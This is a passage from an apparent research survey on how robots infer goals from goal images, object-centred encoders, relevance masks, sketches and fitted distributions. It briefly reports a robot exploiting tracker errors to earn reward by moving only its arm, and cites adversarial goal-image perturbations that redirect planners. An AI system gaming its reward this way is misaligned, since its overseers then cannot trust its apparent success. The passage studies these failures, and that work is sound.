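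For pick-and-place tasks, the earlier model received three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. Its successor, RoboJEPA, received only the final image, which made the task harder. RoboJEPA's 27% success rate at pick-and-place therefore does not show that it is the worse model.

V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to camera position. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They then moved the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees, and recorded 200 random arm movements at each position. For each movement, they compared the real action with the one the model inferred from the frames before and after it.

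The inferred movements were rotated away from the correct direction by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. The model has to work out from the picture which way each command will move the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view. Because the error was mostly a rotation, a robot could measure it with random movements and correct for it, though the researchers did not do so in their tests. An encoder that ignored the camera's position would remove information the planner needs, even though that position doesn't affect whether the mug is on coaster 3.

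Zholus and colleagues tested whether RoboJEPA responds to objects as well as to the arm. In a simulated pushing task, the starting view and the goal image showed the robot in the same pose and differed only in the position of one object. No model succeeded until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, even though success only required moving the object towards its target. Models learned to match arm positions with about a hundredth of that computation. In the real-world tests, the researchers recorded each goal image on the robot itself, so the success rates are little evidence of how the models would handle photographs taken in different light.

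Alrasheed and colleagues tested how well four video encoders handle degraded images, attaching the same small predictor and planner to each and using them to open drawers and close doors in simulation. With clean images, both V-JEPA encoders succeeded in nearly every trial, while the other two failed in most. Under three kinds of image corruption and occlusion, V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder that RoboJEPA uses, did best, succeeding in 83 of 180 trials. VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos with text, succeeded in 12, and VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels, succeeded in 1. The encoders also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective.

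*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can redirect a planner by making imperceptible changes to the goal image, even though the planner tolerates random noise.

### Why no fixed invariance suits every task

An embedding that barely changes when the picture does can still be a poor one. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out random blocks of video, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Yet a classifier using those embeddings recognised the action in only 2.7% of videos. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings changed more, but a classifier using them was 46.1% accurate.

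Encoders can also lose information about the objects in a scene. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, describe a world model that solves PushT but succeeds in under 1% of trials in scenes where only a small part of the picture moves. They could not recover the objects' positions from its embeddings. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which embeddings still differ between scenes but omit physical information the planner needs.

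A planner cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. If two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same embedding, φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂), then any score of the form *f*(φ(*s*), φ(*g*)) is the same for both. A learned score like the one in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* could weigh the information in the embedding better than distance does, but it could not add information to it.

At the kitchen table, an encoder that records only the mug's position sorts the 4,096 states into four groups of 1,024, which is ideal for the owner's original task. But suppose the owner wants the lamp on and photographs the table with the lamp lit and the mug where it already stands. The distance to the goal is zero before the robot moves, so the planner can't reduce it by flipping the switch. Encoders that represent each object separately or learn from captions have the same limit whenever they give both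 lamp settings the same embedding.

No single encoder can safely ignore any of the six features if the owner might ask for any one of them. Any two different states of the table differ in at least one feature, such as the curtain. The task "put the curtain where it is in the first state" is then complete in the first state but not in the second, so the encoder has to give them different embeddings. This is true of every pair, so each of the 4,096 states needs its own embedding. The encoder can still ignore things that hardly any household task depends on, such as camera noise, but lighting is not one of them. Keeping all six features also leaves the original ambiguity, because plain distance then counts every difference from the photograph as an error.

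Choosing only features the robot can control rules out goals it cannot affect, but doesn't identify which features define the task. The robot can move the plate as easily as the mug, yet the owner doesn't care where the plate stands. A feature the robot cannot control can also matter. If the owner wants the mug out of direct sunlight, the right coaster depends on how far the curtain is open, even if the robot cannot move the curtain.

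## Goals described object by object

An *object-centred encoder* produces a separate short embedding for each object instead of one embedding for the whole picture. It can keep the information about the whole table while letting a program compare just the mugs in the camera frame and the goal image, ignoring the wall or the plate.

### Splitting a picture into objects

The encoder usually has to find the objects without labels. A common method, *slot attention*, divides each patch of the picture among a fixed number of embeddings called *slots*. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses it to plan towards goal images. The network scores how well each patch fits each slot and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 for every patch. If a patch from the mug's rim scores 3, 1 and 0 for three slots, its shares are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, or about 84%, 11% and 4%.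 The network then updates each slot with a weighted average of its patches, and can repeat the process. Training favours slots from which a second network can rebuild the picture.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) gives an example with 196 patches and seven slots. One slot covered the table background with 122 patches, while smaller slots covered the cube and the goal marker.

A slot has no separate entry for position. A *keypoint* is a position in the picture, and a *particle* is a keypoint with further attributes. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, give each particle two numbers for position, two for size, one for depth, one for transparency and four for appearance. With 24 particles, a 128 × 128 pixel picture becomes 240 numbers. One extra particle holds the background, and the researchers discard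 it before training the robot.

This encoder also learns by reconstruction, so it still has to record the background, but it stores the background where a program can delete it. Lighting is harder to remove, because a brighter lamp also changes how the mug looks. *GOLeWM* (2026) avoids reconstruction and trains its slots to predict how actions will change the scene. Across four benchmarks, it had the highest average success of the models compared, but its success on PushT fell sharply without an additional prediction about the whole picture.

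### Matching mug to mug

Object-centred encoders generally return objects in no fixed order, so a program has to match objects in the camera frame to objects in the goal image. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduced a simple rule for this in SMORL (self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning). Each object has a "what" part for its appearance and a "where" part for its position and size. For a chosen goal object, the program finds the object in the current frame with the most similar "what", and the reward is minus the distance between their "where" parts. If nothing looks similar enough, the robot receives a fixed penalty.

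Suppose the coasters are 10 cm apart, and so are the place mats. The mug in the goal image has the appearance (0.9, 0.2). The current frame contains a mug with the appearance (0.8, 0.2) and a plate with (0.1, 0.7). Their distances from the goal mug's appearance are 0.1 and about 0.94, so the program picks the mug. If the mug is on coaster 1 and the goal is coaster 3, the reward, counting only position in centimetres, is −20.

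To score several objects at once, Haramati and colleagues use a version of the *Chamfer distance*, which compares two sets. The ordinary version takes each member of one set, measures the distance to the closest member of the other, averages these distances, and then does the same in the opposite direction. The 2024 version chooses the pairs by appearance and measures the distance by position. In simplified form it is

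*d*(*X*, *Y*) = (1/|*X*|) Σ |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*m*(*x*))| + (1/|*Y*|) Σ |*p*(*y*) − *p*(*m*(*y*))|,

where *X* contains the objects in the current frame, *Y* contains those in the goal image, *p* is position, and *m* picks the most similar-looking object in the other set. The sums run over all *x* in *X* and all *y* in *Y*.

| Current scene | Mug error | Plate error | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster 1, plate on mat 2 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 + 20 = 40 |
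| Mug on coaster 3, plate on mat 2 | 0 cm | 20 cm | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Mug on coaster 3, plate on mat 4 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 |

The goal image shows the mug on coaster 3 and the plate on mat 4. In the second row, the owner is satisfied, but the robot can still gain 20 by moving the plate. If objects were paired by position alone, the score would also be 0 with the mug and plate swapped.

The full formula corrects for objects that the encoder represents more than once. Suppose three particles cover the mug, which is 20 cm from its goal, and one covers the plate, which is already in place. A plain average over the particles in the current frame is (3 × 20 + 0)/4 = 15 cm. The corrected version averages the three mug particles first and gives (20 + 0)/2 = 10 cm, so the mug and the plate count equally.

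Spieler and colleagues instead match slots one to one. They choose the pairing with the smallest distances and use the squared difference between the paired embeddings as the planner's cost. This cost includes any slot that holds the background, so a photograph taken in different light can still mislead the planner.

### One object at a time

During training, SMORL generates its own goals. It picks an object from the first frame, samples a new position for it, and rewards the robot for pushing the object there. At test time, it extracts all the objects from the goal image and makes each one a separate goal. The robot works on one goal for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next unsolved one.

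Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that pushed small pucks across a table. When they supplied the true coordinates, SMORL could rearrange three or four pucks, while a standard algorithm that received all the coordinates in one list failed to rearrange any. With camera images, they tested only one or two pucks. SMORL came significantly closer to the goal positions than two systems with whole-image embeddings when the pucks started in random places, and did about as well as the better one when they started in fixed places. It still did much worse than an agent with the true coordinates. An agent trained with two pucks handled one about as well as an agent trained with one, but the image tests did not include more pucks than in training.

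Working on one object at a time assumes that the goals don't interfere with each other. If the mug's destination is next to the plate's, pushing one object into place may knock the other away.

### Taking several objects into account

Haramati and colleagues designed ECRL (entity-centric reinforcement learning) for such interactions. Its policy receives all the particles from two cameras, for both the current scene and the goal. A *transformer*, a network that learns which items in a set are relevant to each other, relates the current particles first to each other and then to the goal particles, so the policy doesn't need an explicit rule for matching them when it runs.

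In simulation, an arm pushed three coloured cubes to the positions in a goal image. ECRL succeeded in 92% of trials with rewards based on the true positions. When all the goals were adjacent, ECRL succeeded in 71% of trials from images, about the same as SMORL with true coordinates. ECRL reached 96% with true coordinates, so vision alone does not explain SMORL's lower success rate.

Replacing the true-position reward with the Chamfer reward cut success with three cubes from 92% to 58%. SMORL, also trained entirely from images, reached 51%. With two cubes, SMORL did better, succeeding 84% of the time compared with 77%. Haramati and colleagues attribute the lower scores to noisy particles and to cubes hidden behind others, since even one hidden cube makes the reward unreliable.

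Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) later showed more directly, in *EC-Diffuser*, how much the split into objects contributes. They trained a policy to imitate demonstrations of the same kind of pushing. With particles, it placed all three cubes correctly in 89% of trials. When they replaced the particles with a single whole-image embedding, success fell to under 1%. With only one cube, the particle version succeeded in 95% of trials and the whole-image version in 83%.

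### More objects than in training

A policy that applies similar reasoning to every particle may also work with more objects than it has practised on. Haramati and colleagues prove a limited version of this, assuming that an action's value is an average over the objects of attention-weighted terms. Suppose training on up to *M* objects leaves an error below ε in the value and below δ in the attention weights. With *M* + *k* objects, the error in the value is then at most

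3ε + (3(*M* + *k*) + 2)·δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Each extra object adds 3δ/(1 − γ) to the bound. The proof requires *k* to be at most *M* − 1, so training on three objects covers five but not six.

*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents HECRL, the strongest follow-up that plans from goal images. Its simulated robot has to pick up and place cubes as well as push them, and learns from a fixed set of recordings. A generator proposes intermediate arrangements of particles. The program discards those that seem out of the policy's reach and chooses the remaining one closest to the goal. In tests with true positions, the proposed arrangements moved an average of 1.4 of the three cubes, compared with about 3 for an alternative generator. Moving fewer cubes gives the policy a simpler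 task at each stage.

The table shows how often all the cubes reached their goals. All three policies used images and had trained on three cubes.

| Cubes | ECRL, pushing | 2026 tasks, without subgoals | 2026 tasks, HECRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 48% | 77% |
| 3 (training) | 84% | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 72% | 12% | 38% |
| 5 | 57% | 4% | 19% |
| 6 | 40% | 2% | 10% |

The 2026 tasks are harder, so HECRL's lower scores do not show that it is worse than ECRL. Part of the decline comes from requiring every cube to be placed correctly. With three cubes, ECRL placed 94.2% of individual cubes correctly. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would have completed 0.942⁶, or about 70%, of six-cube trials, but its rate for individual cubes also fell, to 82.6%. Better vision would not completely solve the problem, since HECRL completed only 26% of six-cube trials even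 when given the cubes' true positions.

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, trained a system on at most nine cubes and used it on up to 30. The system selects one cube and presents it to an existing single-object skill as though it were alone. A second network adjusts the skill's inputs and actions to avoid the other cubes, using a fixed-size description of the surroundings. The system needs a goal position for every cube, so if the goal were given as a photograph, another program would first have to extract these positions.

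### When the split goes wrong

Haramati and colleagues also tried slot attention in ECRL. Slot attention often put two cubes in one slot, and the robot learned to push both to the midpoint between their goals. The success rate with two cubes was about zero. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that its method can merge similar neighbouring objects in crowded scenes and lose very small ones in the background.

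The opposite error is splitting one object across several slots. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) explains that reconstruction doesn't penalise this as long as the slots together rebuild the picture. Its method starts training with a few slots and adds more later, while *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots that overlap. Qi and colleagues consider dividing natural images into objects without supervision far from solved.

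Matching by appearance also fails when appearance changes. ECRL's encoder represented unfamiliar colours as the nearest familiar ones, for example brown as green. Haramati and colleagues suggest that, because of shading, the encoder sometimes represented the same cube as different colours in the two pictures. Success with three cubes fell from 92% to 55% when the colours were new to the whole system.

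Identical objects cause a similar problem. Suppose two matching mugs stand on coasters 1 and 3, exactly as in the photograph. If slight differences in shading make each mug look more like the other's picture than its own, the Chamfer distance is 40 even though nothing needs to move. Matching by position as well as appearance would fix this if the mugs were interchangeable, but not if one belonged to a guest and had to stand on a particular coaster.

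A robot can exploit matching errors during training. An early version of SMORL tracked objects from frame to frame, and the robot learned to hold its arm over a puck until the tracker mistook the arm for the puck. It could then earn the reward by moving only its arm. Hidden objects also remain a problem. The 2026 paper changed two test tasks because a goal image could not show where a cube was inside a closed drawer.

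The usual description of an object also suits some goals poorly. A reward based on position ignores which way the mug's handle points and whether a shirt is folded. A crumpled shirt may also look too different from the folded one for the program to match them. Spilled water can divide into several puddles, which leaves no stable object to match. The experiments with SMORL, ECRL and HECRL used pucks, blocks and simple fixtures such as drawers, so they provide no direct evidence about cloth or liquids.

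Tasks defined by relations between objects need a different kind of goal. If the owner wants the mug anywhere to the left of the plate, the Chamfer distance is still smallest for the one arrangement in the photograph. *Set It Up* (2025) instead infers spatial relations from a loosely specified request and then computes positions that satisfy them.

### Which objects count

Separate embeddings let a program leave objects out of the goal, but somebody has to choose which ones to leave out. Haramati and colleagues spent five minutes labelling particles from 20 images, then trained a small classifier to separate cubes from everything else, so that the Chamfer reward ignored the arm. The classifier could not distinguish relevant cubes from irrelevant ones, because every cube in the goal image was part of the task.

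In the kitchen table example, discarding the background and the arm and comparing only positions reduces the possible goals from 63 to three: the position of the mug, the plate, or both. The photograph fits all three. The owner could mark the mug in the picture or name it, but the program would then have to drop the plate from both sets. If it dropped the plate only from the goal image, the formula above would pair the real plate with the mug and penalise the plate's distance from coaster 3.

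Even after someone has chosen the objects, it can be unclear how many should move. In one demonstration, ECRL received a picture of three cubes in different colours, while the table held 12 cubes, four of each colour. The robot gathered all four cubes of each colour around the position of the matching cube in the picture. The picture fits that task, but it also fits putting one cube of each colour in place and leaving the other nine alone.

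## Marking which parts of a goal image count

A person can settle many of these questions by marking which parts of the goal image count, so the robot doesn't have to infer them. The mark can be a list of ones and zeros, an outline around the mug, or a drawing that leaves out the plate. The robot keeps its information about the lamp and the curtain, and the person can mark something different for the next task.

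### Giving the robot a mask with the goal

In *goal-set hindsight relabelling*, the method that Vélez García and colleagues propose, the robot receives a relevance mask *q* along with the goal. A reference state *g*, such as the photographed one, supplies the desired values, and *q* selects the features that have to match. Measurements in centimetres almost never match exactly, so the method uses a masked distance,

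*d*_q(*s*, *g*) = (1/|*q*|) Σ *q*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)²,

where |*q*| is the number of ones in the mask. State *s* counts as a success if this distance is no greater than a tolerance ε.

Suppose the robot records the positions of the mug, the plate and its gripper in centimetres. The reference state is (30, 40, 0), the current state is (29, 20, 15), and ε is 4.

| Mask | Masked distance | Success? |
|---|---|---|
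| (1, 0, 0): mug | 1² / 1 = 1 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0): mug and plate | (1² + 20²) / 2 = 200.5 | no |
| (1, 1, 1): everything | (1² + 20² + 15²) / 3 ≈ 208.7 | no |

Because the score is an average, adding requirements can loosen the test for the mug unless the designer lowers the tolerance. A mug that is 3 cm out of place scores 9 under the first mask and fails. Under the last mask, it scores only 3 and passes if the plate and gripper are exactly right. When testing individual goals, Vélez García and colleagues set a separate limit for each quantity, such as 4 cm for a cube's position and 20 degrees for its rotation.

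The robot learns from recordings without rewards. The training program builds each example as follows.

1. It draws a state from a recording, together with the action taken there and the state that followed.
2. It picks a reference state. To train the policy, this is always a later state from the same recording. To train the network that estimates progress, it is a later state half the time, the current state 20% of the time, and a random state from all the recordings otherwise.
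3. It draws a random mask. In 15% of cases the mask is all ones, in another 15% the ones are scattered, and in the rest they form one to four blocks of neighbouring entries.
4. It replaces the unmarked entries in the current and reference states with learned placeholder values, and gives the network both lists and the mask.
5. It applies the success test, and the learning algorithm updates the network in its usual way.

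The network also receives the unaltered current state, because the robot needs its gripper's position even when the gripper doesn't affect success. Since the mask changes from one example to the next, the network learns to respond to it, and one trained model can serve many tasks. The random blocks rely on the order of the list, in which related numbers, such as the three coordinates of a cube, usually sit side by side, so nobody has to label the features.

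### What the masks improved

Vélez García and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots learn from recordings to reach goals. They compared it with ordinary relabelling, which requires the full state to match, and with an oracle, a goal space they restricted before training to the features in the task's official success test. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five learning algorithms.

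| Tasks | Full state | Random masks | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (five tasks) | 24.5 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| PointMaze (two mazes) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| AntMaze (one maze) | 55.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 |

The manipulation tasks involve moving cubes and other objects, but the full state also includes the arm's joints, the gripper and their velocities. In one successful run, a model trained on full states kept estimating a near-maximum distance to the goal, even as the cube reached its target. The estimate from the model trained with masks fell as the cube approached.

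PointMaze is a control because its state contains little besides the position that defines success. If random masks helped merely by making training more varied, they should have helped there too. But the three PointMaze scores are almost identical, which supports the explanation that the improvement in manipulation comes from ignoring nuisance features.

AntMaze fits this explanation less well. A legged robot must reach a place in a maze, so its joint positions are nuisance features, and the oracle's score shows how much the robot could gain by ignoring them. Yet random masks did slightly worse than full states on average. Two of the five algorithms improved, but two others lost about 30 percentage points. Masks built from named groups of features, which require someone to label the state, raised the average to 68. On the manipulation tasks, the named groups averaged 55.0, the same as random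 masks.

The results behind the manipulation average also vary widely. On one task with two cubes, random masks scored 32 and the oracle scored 88 with one learning algorithm, but with another, random masks scored 55 and the oracle 28.

The oracle must be retrained whenever the definition of success changes. To test whether masks avoid this, the researchers gave a trained model seven kinds of goal in a one-cube scene without retraining it. They ran 100 trials per kind of goal with each trained copy of the model. The first two kinds in the table share a mask, but the second uses reference states in which the cube is in the air.

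| What has to match | Full-state training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |

Goals that involved the cube's rotation stayed hard. The mask did not improve results on goals that specified rotation alone, and the model did much worse than one trained on full states when goals specified both position and rotation. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few useful examples of such goals, or that the marked features may interfere with each other in training. At the kitchen table, a robot like this might handle "the mug on coaster 3" reliably but often fail at "the mug on coaster 3 with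 its handle towards the door".

### Marking a region of a picture

These experiments used lists of named quantities, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel gives the mug's position. A person can still mark the pixels that show the mug, creating an *image mask*, a black-and-white picture in which the white area covers the chosen object. The mask doesn't specify which of the object's features count.

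*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses image masks to direct an agent in the video game Minecraft. A person chooses a view that contains the target, marks the target in it, and selects an action, such as approaching or breaking the target. The view doesn't have to come from the agent's own camera. In one run, the person marked a hay bale that was hidden from the agent behind a house, and the agent went round the house and found it.

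To follow such a mark, the agent has to recognise the target from a different angle. An agent trained only to imitate recorded play averaged 65% success on three tasks. Success rose to 71% when it also learned to predict whether the target was in view, and to 94% when it learned to predict the target's location in its view as well. The predicted location still drifted off distant targets as the agent approached them, and the agent sometimes stopped one step short when its view differed greatly from the goal image.

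The unmarked part of the picture was still useful, because the agent used the surroundings to tell the marked tree from a similar one in the same scene. Cai and colleagues also tried a goal view of a house seen from the sky in a different Minecraft world, and the agent went to a house that looked similar. An outline around a house can therefore mean either that particular house or any house like it.

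A program can also mark the target in the robot's current view. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shahriar, Wang and colleagues put a box around the target in every camera frame. When the boxes were computed from the target's true position, two simulated arms came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, with both familiar and new objects. Policies given a close-up photograph of the target instead of a box learned poorly. But most tasks require more than reaching an object, and Shahriar and colleagues note that a box around a cup doesn't show whether to reach for the handle or the middle.

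In the experiments on a real arm, object detectors drew the boxes, and the reward increased with the size of the box because the target appears larger to a camera near the gripper as the arm approaches. With one detector, the robot learned to reach its targets. The other detector often put boxes in the wrong place, and the robot pursued the reward from these false boxes instead of reaching the target. Newer systems such as *RAIN* (2026) use a vision-language model to choose the mask from a typed instruction.

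A *crop* removes everything outside the chosen part of the picture. *Interleave-VLA* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lets a person replace the names in a typed instruction with pictures, so that "place the spoon into the pot" becomes "place", a picture, "into" and another picture. The person can crop the object from the screen, find a photograph of it online or draw it. In simulated tests with such pictures, the robot picked the correct object in 86–100% of trials and completed the task in 49–81%, so in most failed trials it had still picked the correct object.

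With simple marks, a person can also show what should happen to the object. In *Robotic Visual Instruction* (2025), the user circles an object on the camera image to select it and draws an arrow from where the robot should grasp it to its destination. A circle with an arrow specifies a rotation, and colours give the order of the steps. The owner of the kitchen table could draw one arrow from the mug to coaster 3. If the robot assumes that people mark every rotation they care about, it can let the handle point in any direction.

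The owner can also make a goal image by editing a picture of the current scene. In a user study of *ImageInThat* (2025), people gave instructions for four kitchen tasks with less effort by manipulating images than by typing. If the owner moves only the mug in the picture, the plate already matches the goal and the robot has no reason to correct the plate's position. This also avoids the accidental shifts that Bui and colleagues suspected in their goal images. However, the edited image doesn't show whether the robot may move the plate while reaching for the mug.

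### Drawing the goal by hand

A person sketching the finished scene can leave out whatever doesn't count. To train their sketch policy, Sundaresan and colleagues needed a drawing for each of about 80,000 recordings. They drew only 500 by hand, tracing final frames and omitting the robot's arm. They used these drawings to adapt a network that had already learned, from a larger collection of other people's drawings, to turn photographs into sketches. The network then sketched the last frame of every recording, and through hindsight relabelling each sketch became the goal for its recording. They also trained the policy on coloured sketches, edge-detected pictures and ordinary photographs so that it would accept goals with different amounts of detail.

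In the test with distractors, the sketch policy left objects an average of 4.8 pixels from their intended positions, compared with 8.0 for the goal-image policy, which often picked up and put down the wrong object. However, the researchers seem to have added the distractors after taking the goal photographs, so the photographs probably didn't show them either. If so, the test shows that training on sketches makes a policy less sensitive to clutter, but not that the policy used objects' absence from the sketch to infer that they were irrelevant.

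Another test used 15 tasks that were hard to specify in words. Some instructions mentioned an orange when several were on the table. Others used phrases missing from the language policy's training, such as "move left apple near orange" or "complete the rainbow". The sketch policy had an average error of 4.5 pixels and retried excessively in 13% of runs, compared with 8.0 pixels and 40% for the language policy. The language policy was RT-1, an early model with a narrow range of commands, so the size of this advantage is weak evidence about current robots.

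When moving one object near another, the sketch policy had an average error of 3.5 pixels with sketches traced over a photograph of the goal and 7.2 pixels with free-hand sketches. Traced sketches by six other people worked about as well as the researchers' own. At home, the owner would usually have no photograph of the finished scene, but could trace the fixed parts of the current view and draw the mug in its new place. Sundaresan and colleagues later showed that the method also works with another robot arm and a different type of policy, on tasks that include setting a table.

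Leaving an object out of a drawing is ambiguous unless the robot has a convention for interpreting omissions. A missing plate could mean that the plate may go anywhere, that it should stay where it is, or that the robot should take it off the table. Drawing the plate is also ambiguous, because the plate may be part of the goal or may only show where the mug belongs. The sketches in this experiment included table edges and drawer handles, which help the policy line up the drawing with the scene.

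Later systems use sketches to convey other kinds of information. *Stack It Up!* (2025) takes a hand-drawn front view of a building and extracts relations such as "left of" and patterns such as a bridge on two pillars, ignoring the inexact distances. It can therefore express goals as relations, which no relevance mask can do. The front view hides the supports at the back, so the system has to add them. In Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues' *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025), people draw the path the robot's arm should take. These sketches help the robot learn the movement but don't show which features of the final scene count.

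### Knowing what to mark

Vélez García and colleagues expect that applying their method to images will require replacing the named quantities with learned features, object slots or keypoints. An object-centred encoder could supply some of these. If a particle represented a mug, a mask could keep its two position numbers and drop those for size and appearance. But the encoder would have to find the mug reliably and store its position separately from everything else. If it gave the mug and the plate a single slot, no mask could select one without the other.

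Someone also has to know the right mask. The state in the one-cube experiment has 28 numbers, which allow 2²⁸ − 1 = 268,435,455 masks, too many for anyone to choose from a complete list. The researchers took the masks from their tests' definitions of success, so their results show how well a robot follows a correct mask but not how often people would supply one. An owner who marks only the mug's position probably also wants the mug upright, but may find this too obvious to mark. The robot could then pass the test even if it left the mug on its side.

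## Inferring the goal from several varied examples

An owner who can't say which features matter can usually recognise a satisfactory table, and can photograph several examples. If a feature varies across the photographs and the owner is satisfied with all of them, that feature is probably irrelevant. The differences between the photographs can therefore partly replace a mask.

### What a second photograph rules out

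The first photograph of the kitchen table fits 63 relevance masks. Suppose a second photograph shows the mug on coaster 3 again, with the same orientation and lamp setting, but the plate, the arm and the curtain have all changed. The robot can discard every mask that marks any of these three features, because the second state would be a failure under that mask. Each remaining mask marks at least one of mug position, mug orientation and lamp setting, and nothing else, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 masks.

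The more the photographs differ, the more masks they rule out. Ten photographs of an unchanged table still leave 63 masks, while two photographs that share only the mug's position leave one. Suppose each of the five nuisance features takes one of its four values at random in every photograph. The chance that a given feature stays the same in all *n* photographs is then 1/4ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the following results.

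| Photographs | Average number of masks left | Chance that only the correct mask is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 24% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 92% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 98% |

Real photographs rarely vary this much, since someone who photographs a table twice in one evening will probably leave the lamp alone.

The drop from 63 to 7 also depends on the assumption that a feature either has to match or is free. In the larger family of 262,143 goal sets, where the owner may accept some values of a feature and reject others, the second photograph leaves 32,767. The photograph shows that the plate may be on mat 2 as well as mat 4, but it provides no evidence about mats 1 and 3. A robot that reasons with masks concludes that all four mats are allowed, which would be a mistake if the owner keeps mat 1 clear for a guest.

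Varied examples can mislead such a robot when the goal is a relation between objects. If the owner wants the mug anywhere to the left of the plate, the second photograph might show the mug on coaster 1 and the plate on mat 2. Both positions have changed, so the robot discards every mask that marks either position. It concludes that neither position matters, although the task is entirely about where the mug is relative to the plate.

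### Fitting a distribution to the examples

Exact matching is also too strict for measured positions. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021), short for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning, replaces the mask with a probability distribution over states. The person provides examples of finished states, a program fits a distribution to them, and the robot earns more reward the more probable its current state is under that distribution.

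The simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in several dimensions. It has a mean *m*, which is the average of the examples, and a covariance matrix *S*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Leaving out constants, the reward for state *s* is

*r*(*s*) = −0.5 (*s* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*s* − *m*).

When the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's squared distance from its average by that feature's variance, adds up the results and halves the total. The robot's penalty for departing from the average is therefore largest in the features that varied least.

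Suppose the owner provides five examples, with positions in centimetres from the left edge of the table.

| Example | Mug | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 25 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 35 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 45 |
| Mean | 10.0 | 25 |
| Variance | 0.032 | 200 |
| Inverse variance | 31.25 | 0.005 |

The covariance between the two positions is zero, so the inverse variances are the only weights in the formula. A mug 2 cm out of place incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 31.25 × 2² = 62.5. A plate 20 cm from its average position incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 0.005 × 20² = 1. This small penalty still gives the robot a reason to push the plate to the 25 cm mark, which the owner never asked for. Nasiriany and colleagues avoid this by setting every entry of *S*⁻¹ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero. The plate's weight of 0.005 becomes zero, so its position no longer affects the reward.

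The threshold of 0.25 depends on the unit of measurement. When features vary independently, it discards any with a standard deviation above 2 units. If the program recorded the same positions in metres, the plate's inverse variance would be 50, and the plate would stay in the goal.

One bad example can also make the reward useless. If the owner mistakenly puts the mug at 20 cm in the fifth example, every entry of *S*⁻¹ falls below 0.25. The program then sets them all to zero, so the robot receives the same reward whatever it does.

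The entries of *S* off the diagonal allow the Gaussian to represent some relations. Suppose the mug stands at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 cm in the five examples, and the plate is always about 10 cm to its right, at 15.2, 24.8, 35.0, 44.8 and 55.2 cm. Each position varies widely, but the gap between them hardly varies at all. If *a* and *b* are the distances of the mug and the plate from their average positions, the reward works out as

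*r* = −0.5 [31.25 (*a* − *b*)² + 0.005 *a*²].

The penalty is 0.25 for moving both objects 10 cm to the right and 62.5 for moving the plate alone by 2 cm. The masks could not express this kind of task. Nasiriany and colleagues give the example of packing items into a box, where the items' positions matter only relative to the box.

A Gaussian still can't represent "anywhere to the left of the plate", because it always gives one particular gap the highest probability density. It also handles either-or goals badly. If half of the examples show the mug on coaster 1 and half on coaster 3, the mean is at coaster 2, where the owner never put it. For such tasks, Nasiriany and colleagues use a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have a separate peak for each acceptable place. For images, they fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of the example pictures, so the result depends on which features the encoder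 keeps.

With a flexible enough distribution, the method could represent any reward *r*(*s*) that depends only on the state, because the logarithm of a distribution proportional to exp(*r*(*s*)) is *r*(*s*) plus a constant. But a more flexible distribution needs more data. Even a single Gaussian needs more examples than features. Otherwise *S* has no inverse, and with only one goal image every variance is zero.

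### Testing the learned goals

The robot's policy takes the mean and covariance as inputs, so one network can serve many tasks. To train it, Nasiriany and colleagues extended hindsight relabelling. They replace the mean with a state that the robot reached later in the same episode, and the covariance with one drawn at random from earlier training. The policy therefore practises reaching the same state under different definitions of what matters, which is similar to training with the random masks of Vélez García and colleagues.

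In simulation, the researchers gave the program 30 to 50 examples per task and tested three tasks.

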